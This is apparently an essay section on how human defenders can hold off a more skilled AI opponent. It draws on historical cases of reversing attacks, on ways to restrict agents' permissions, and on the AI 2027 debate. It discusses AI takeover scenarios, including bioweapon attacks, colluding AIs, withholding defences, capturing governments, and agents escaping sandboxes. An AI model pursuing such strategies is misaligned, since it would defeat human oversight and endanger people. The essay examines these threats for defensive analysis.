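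People can also lose these options without the AI doing anything. The more work they hand over to AI systems, the more they lose by switching them off, and the stronger the evidence they will need before doing it. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company in that position could not switch off all its AI at once without weakening its own defences.

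## Changing the rules and building defences

Outside games, defenders can sometimes change the rules, because their home advantage includes the authority to make them. They can void a result after the event, whereas a chess player who has lost a queen can't persuade the arbiter to cancel the capture. Defenders can also change what counts as a valid move before the opponent tries it again, and use the time before a conflict to restrict what an opponent can do and to build new defences.

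### Forged banknotes

Two readers of titotal's chess essay disagreed about how much this authority is worth. The first had examined institutions such as the US Federal Reserve and Congress the way a security engineer examines software, and thought they would be easy to bring down. This reader believed civilisation has survived mainly because no opponent has simply wanted to destroy it. The two discussed Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to flood Britain with forged banknotes. The first reader argued that Germany came close to wrecking British money but held back for fear that Britain would do the same. The second answered that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth, and then issued a more secure note. People can rewrite the rules of a society when they need to, as they did when they separated their currencies from gold.

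The attack they were arguing about never took place. Hitler wanted aircraft to drop the notes over Britain, but Germany instead used a small part of them to pay for imports and spies. According to The National Archives, the forgers made 8,965,085 notes with a face value of £134,610,945. About £10.4 million of this went into circulation, nearly all of it abroad. The forgeries equalled about 11% of the Bank of England notes in circulation at the end of 1944, and the part that circulated equalled less than 1%. When someone asked for evidence that Germany had feared retaliation, the first reader couldn't find a clear source. According to a comment under The National Archives' article, however, Britain dropped its own plan to scatter German notes because Germany might respond in kind.

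Officials had foreseen an air drop of forged notes before the war. The Bank of England's *Bank Notes*, a chapter of its war history, describes a debate about whether to keep a new design in reserve. Some doubted it would help, since the enemy might soon copy that too. In 1940 the Bank issued £1 and 10-shilling notes in new colours, with a metal thread in the paper. The German forgers copied notes of £5 and above, which had no thread.

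The Bank received the first nine of these forgeries from Tangier in September 1942, according to the war history. According to the Bank of England's website, the discovery came in 1943, when a clerk checked a serial number in a ledger and found that the Bank had already paid that note. In April 1943 the Bank stopped issuing notes of £10 and above, when £65.7 million of them were in circulation. They remained legal tender until 30 April 1945, more than two and a half years after the discovery at Tangier.

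The website presents this withdrawal as the Bank's response to the forgeries. The war history, which cites officials' letters from the time, calls forgery a secondary consideration and gives more weight to the coming end of postal censorship. The Bank kept the £5 note, although about half of the high-value forgeries it received during the war were fives. The public held too many £5 notes and used them too widely in trade for the Bank to withdraw them, so it redesigned the note instead. Rules can be hardest to change where an attack does the most damage, because attackers and ordinary users often want the same thing.

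Changing the rules in Britain didn't restore trust in its banknotes abroad. In 1945 MI5, the British security service, reported that people in neutral European countries would accept Bank of England notes only at a very large discount. The British public had no £10 note until 1964.

### A reversed theft and a day of cancelled trades

In two later cases, defenders voided a result much faster. The first was on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger of payments in a currency called ether and runs programs known as smart contracts. One of these programs, The DAO, was an investment fund. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* reports that 11,000 backers put in more than $150 million. On 17 June 2016 (the date given by LexBlog), an attacker used a flaw in the program to take about a third of the money, some 3.6 million ether worth about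 $50 million.

The program's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* describes how friendly hackers used this delay to exploit the same flaw, starting on 21 June, and move about 8.1 million ether into funds they controlled. They could also have pursued the attacker's share, but each side could then have kept following the other into new funds forever.

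On 24 June developers proposed a "soft fork", a rule change that would have blocked the attacker's transactions. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) noted that day how much debate it took to agree on something of this scale. Developers soon abandoned the soft fork because it would have exposed the network to a new kind of attack. The remaining option was a "hard fork", which would move the ether directly but would split the network unless everyone adopted it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on 15 July that there was no right decision and that the Ethereum Foundation could not make the decision alone.

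The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, announced in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it had moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' funds into a contract that repaid investors. About 85% of miners, who ran the computers that recorded transactions, switched to the new ledger. *Ethereum Block 1,920,000* reports that a similar share of votes favoured the fork, and that some miners refused to switch because the fault lay in The DAO's program and not in Ethereum itself.

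The minority who opposed the fork kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence called the original blockchain "absolute truth". Fortune (2016) reports that opponents also complained of conflicts of interest. Buterin (2016) said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into the new ledger but had never opposed the existence of others. The attacker lost the ether on the ledger most people used but kept the matching coins on the old one, because defenders can void a result only for those who accept their rules.

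The second case was a crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly reported that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel all these trades under existing rules on "clearly erroneous" prices.

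Sellers just inside the 60% line had to bear their losses. If a share had been worth $50, a sale at $19.50 was cancelled, but a seller who got $20.50 lost $29.50. Some buyers lost too. A trader who had bought cheaply and already resold at the normal price owed shares he no longer had once his purchase was cancelled. These people couldn't start a rival ledger, but they could stay out of the market the next time prices fell. Traders told the investigators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade, and regulators approved clearer rules that September.

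| Case | How defenders noticed | What could still be undone | Who had to agree | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | Paper, print and serial numbers | Little, since notes had passed to new owners | The Bank and the government | Over two and a half years |
| The DAO | A public ledger | Nearly everything, because the program delayed withdrawals | Most of the network | 33 days |
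| Trades of 6 May 2010 | Recorded prices | Trades, because payment was not due for three days | The exchanges and their regulator | Hours |

Defenders acted fastest in 2010, when they already had a rule and few organisations had to agree. All three cases concern money, which is mostly a record of who owes what, and records can be changed. No authority can make people forget a secret, bring back the dead or recall every copy of an AI's weights. An AI that expected people to reverse its gains would also have reason to exchange those gains quickly for something harder to take back, such as goods, favours or computing time. Changing the rules is useful only before it has done so.

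### Making the action space smaller

If a large action space favours the more skilled side, defenders should make it smaller, as titotal did by swapping pieces. They can limit an AI's possible actions while they control the computers it runs on or the systems it has to use.

One way to change the rules is to grant an agent fewer permissions. An agent can leak customer files by e-mail only if it can both read the files and send e-mail. If every attack required a combination of three permissions, an agent with 20 permissions would have 1,140 combinations to choose from. Removing half of its permissions would leave 120 combinations, nearly 90% fewer.

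Cutting connections has a similar effect. If 100 computers can all contact each other, there are 4,950 connections between pairs. Dividing them into ten isolated groups of ten leaves 450, and an intruder in one group can't reach the other 90 computers.

Defenders can also slow an opponent down. Another of titotal's readers pointed out that chess players take turns, but a fast AI in the real world might make 1,000 moves for each human one. Compulsory delays create something like turns. During the crash of 2010, an automatic rule paused trading for five seconds in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 index. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. The DAO had a much longer delay on withdrawals, without which the stolen ether would have been gone before anyone could move it.

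Rules can make actions coarser as well as slower. An AI adviser that may answer only yes or no conveys at most one bit per answer, so it would need at least 256 answers to leak a 256-bit encryption key that would fit in a single line of text. It also has far less opportunity to flatter, threaten or mislead the person asking.

In the earlier search model, such restrictions shrink the more skilled side's lead only when they leave fewer options than it can search. That side can examine only 1,000 of the million options, so removing 99.9% of them leaves its lead unchanged. If the AI is working for the defenders, such restrictions also make it less useful, and an AI with no lead finds nothing the defenders couldn't have found themselves.

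The trade-off is this harsh because the model removes options at random. Defenders do better if they can tell dangerous options from useful ones. The darts players lost almost nothing when they could aim at only 61 targets instead of 90,000, so giving an AI a coarser set of actions may preserve most of its usefulness. But this won't stop an attack that works equally well with an approximate action, so coarse controls help most where the harm requires precision and the useful work doesn't.

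Competition makes it harder for a company to accept the cost of restricting its agents. In an invented example, an unrestricted agent earns a company 100 a month but has a 2% chance each month of causing 2,000 in damage. A restricted agent earns 70 and has a 0.2% chance of causing the same damage. After subtracting the average damage, the unrestricted agent is worth 60 a month and the restricted one 66. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on other people, the agents are worth 90 and 69 to the company, so it will choose the unrestricted one unless a rule or a customer prevents it.

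Restrictions also fail if defenders are wrong about which actions are possible. In September, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes through software flaws that nobody had known about, which let them take actions beyond the few they were permitted. Defenders can't impose such restrictions on an AI once it runs on machines outside their control, so they then depend on defences in the rest of the world.

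### Would defensive technology keep up?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI. In its worse ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain wrongly believes its AI shares the company's aims, and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

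Buterin (2025) expects such an AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but he did not dispute the timing in *My response to AI 2027*. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are. This seemed inconsistent to him because the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

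His main example is biology. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that show within hours whether someone is infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. A factor of 18 would reduce that to about 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person. Continuous genetic monitoring might also reveal a new pathogen before it had spread to everyone unnoticed.

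The result depends heavily on how many buildings have the equipment. Suppose the disease spreads equally in all buildings and the equipment improves air quality only where it is installed.

| Share of buildings with better air (invented example) | People infected by each case | Does the outbreak grow? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | Yes |
| 90% | 1.1 | Slowly |
| 100% | 0.8 | No |

One critic of Buterin's essay doubted that many people would prepare at all, and suggested that an AI could design a pathogen to get past the filters it had helped to sell. Buterin concedes that a biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and that these measures don't protect against mosquito-sized drones. He thinks the measures could still deter an attack, because an already powerful AI would risk losing its position if the attack even partly failed.

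Buterin expects defenders to have the long-run advantage in computer security. He argues that if everyone has good tools for finding flaws, developers will run them before release and leave attackers nothing to find. He expects flaws to persist in unimportant software, and where programmers have misunderstood what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence includes a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, but this is weak because it came from a survey by an AI research tool. He admits that he is more optimistic than many experts. The flaws that Mythos found have been repaired slowly, which suggests that the period before defenders gain this advantage could be dangerous.

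He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This argument holds only if the copies are trying to produce secure code.

He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of attempts to manipulate them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for scams and false rumours. A person facing a highly persuasive AI would then have help from one that is only slightly less capable. Getting everyone to use such tools would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key people in companies.

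Buterin says all this holds only if local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control are in charge of physical security, Consensus-1 can't disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He also calls his arguments speculative.

### Who builds the defences

Kokotajlo posted the essay with his replies on the forum LessWrong, where other researchers joined the discussion. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) answers that in the scenario nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The wearable devices and message checkers would have to come from the same untrustworthy AIs, or from small groups that would finish too late. Kokotajlo added that surviving the first attack doesn't win the war. France might keep its power grid running and still face an army of robots built with the industry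 of both the United States and China. By then, he wrote, the AI would be the better player and hold the better cards. If so, the humans would no longer be defenders in this comparison's sense, because they would have lost most of the resources as well as the contest of skill.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, similarly objected that if the best AIs are allied with one another, they can fail to produce defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. He also thinks a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people can criticise in advance, so showing that bioweapons might fail proves little.

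Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build the defences even if they could. He asked where there was an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by conversations with AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that after Covid-19, governments hadn't even stopped laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in protection against the next pandemic. He wrote this before reading Buterin's essay. His examples show that people often don't build defences in ordinary times, when far less is at stake than in the scenario.

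Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that an AI would be taking a risk if it withheld defensive technology. The company's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. Davidson accepted that a real company might not go to this trouble.

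Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous. He compared the staff to today's public, which may not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but hasn't forced it to adopt the reforms that outside experts would put first. Similarly, the AI could conspicuously fund many defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Some staff would be suspicious, but not enough to shut it down. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that a united staff who distrusted the AI would make a difference. He had been imagining a few worried employees under leaders who trusted it.

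Kokotajlo and Buterin come closest to agreement about rival AIs. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack quickly enough. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. So they differ mainly on whether several AIs of comparable ability will exist, and whether at least one will reliably serve the defenders.

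Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too much. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson considers a six-month delay acceptable, because an AI takeover and building defences would both involve years of physical work. Each could be right about a different attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a weekend, while building a robot army would take much longer than six months.

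The number of AIs also matters less if they are all alike. Suppose each of five AIs has a 30% chance of being trustworthy. If these chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one is trustworthy. If all five were built with the same methods and data, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. Demski suspects the second case is closer to the truth, even with hundreds of companies. Defenders would also have to know which AI to trust.

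If no AI is trustworthy, Finnveden expects the AIs to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson sees no reason why they would all prefer siding with each other to making a deal with humans. A single defector could expose the rest. Humans can also offer contracts backed by courts, while promises from an AI that is planning to break the law are hard to rely on.

A simple calculation illustrates how much humans might have to offer an AI in such a bargain. Suppose three AIs would share the world equally after a takeover that has a 50% chance of success. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would accept a guaranteed offer of more than a sixth of the world's resources. If its satisfaction grows only with the square root of its share, a little over 8% is enough. But if it sees only a 50% chance that humans will keep their word, it would want more than a third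 in either case.

Finnveden doubts that humans would make a credible offer of that size, and puts the chance below 50% even if the offer would save them. He also thinks very capable AIs could arrange to have leverage over one another after a takeover, so they wouldn't need to rely on promises. Another reader argued that people can't make a real bargain with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce it or trust any tool the AI gave them to check it. Davidson eventually agreed that sufficiently capable AIs would become good at making useful deals with one another, while humans might well not. He still thought a few people could make a credible offer to an AI that would be satisfied with modest resources.

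### Working through the institutions

An opponent that can influence the people who make the rules doesn't have to fight them. Kokotajlo expects a misaligned AI to help its company outsell or absorb its rivals, and to use its political skill to steer the government. It might even promote regulations that hamper researchers who are close to a better method. Every step could be legal, and the AI would then be able to use the government's power to change the rules for its own ends.

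The reader who thought institutions were fragile compared governments to a version of Stockfish that can search at full speed only while its most important pieces stand close together. An opponent could make it play worse by scattering those pieces. The reader thinks governments are vulnerable in the same way because the people who must plan the defence can themselves be scattered. Leaders also spend much of their effort guarding against rivals and coups, and they owe favours to the factions that put them in power.

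This is one reason Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". An AI that captured a worldwide surveillance system could use it against the people the system was supposed to protect, but air filters in millions of buildings would give it no such power. Kokotajlo replied that protection isn't always feasible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He wants governments to coordinate control of the most advanced AI, though he shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant system.

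Defenders can make their authority harder to capture by dividing it. Suppose five officials can order an emergency change to the rules, and an AI has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them, independently of the others. If any one official can act alone, the AI has a 41% chance of being able to trigger a harmful change. If all five must agree, that danger almost disappears, but the AI now has a 41% chance of being able to block a change that the defenders need. Requiring any three of the five to agree reduces both chances to about 0.9%. But if a single argument would deceive all five, both chances are 10% under all three rules, so it helps to choose officials who rely on different advisers and different AI systems.
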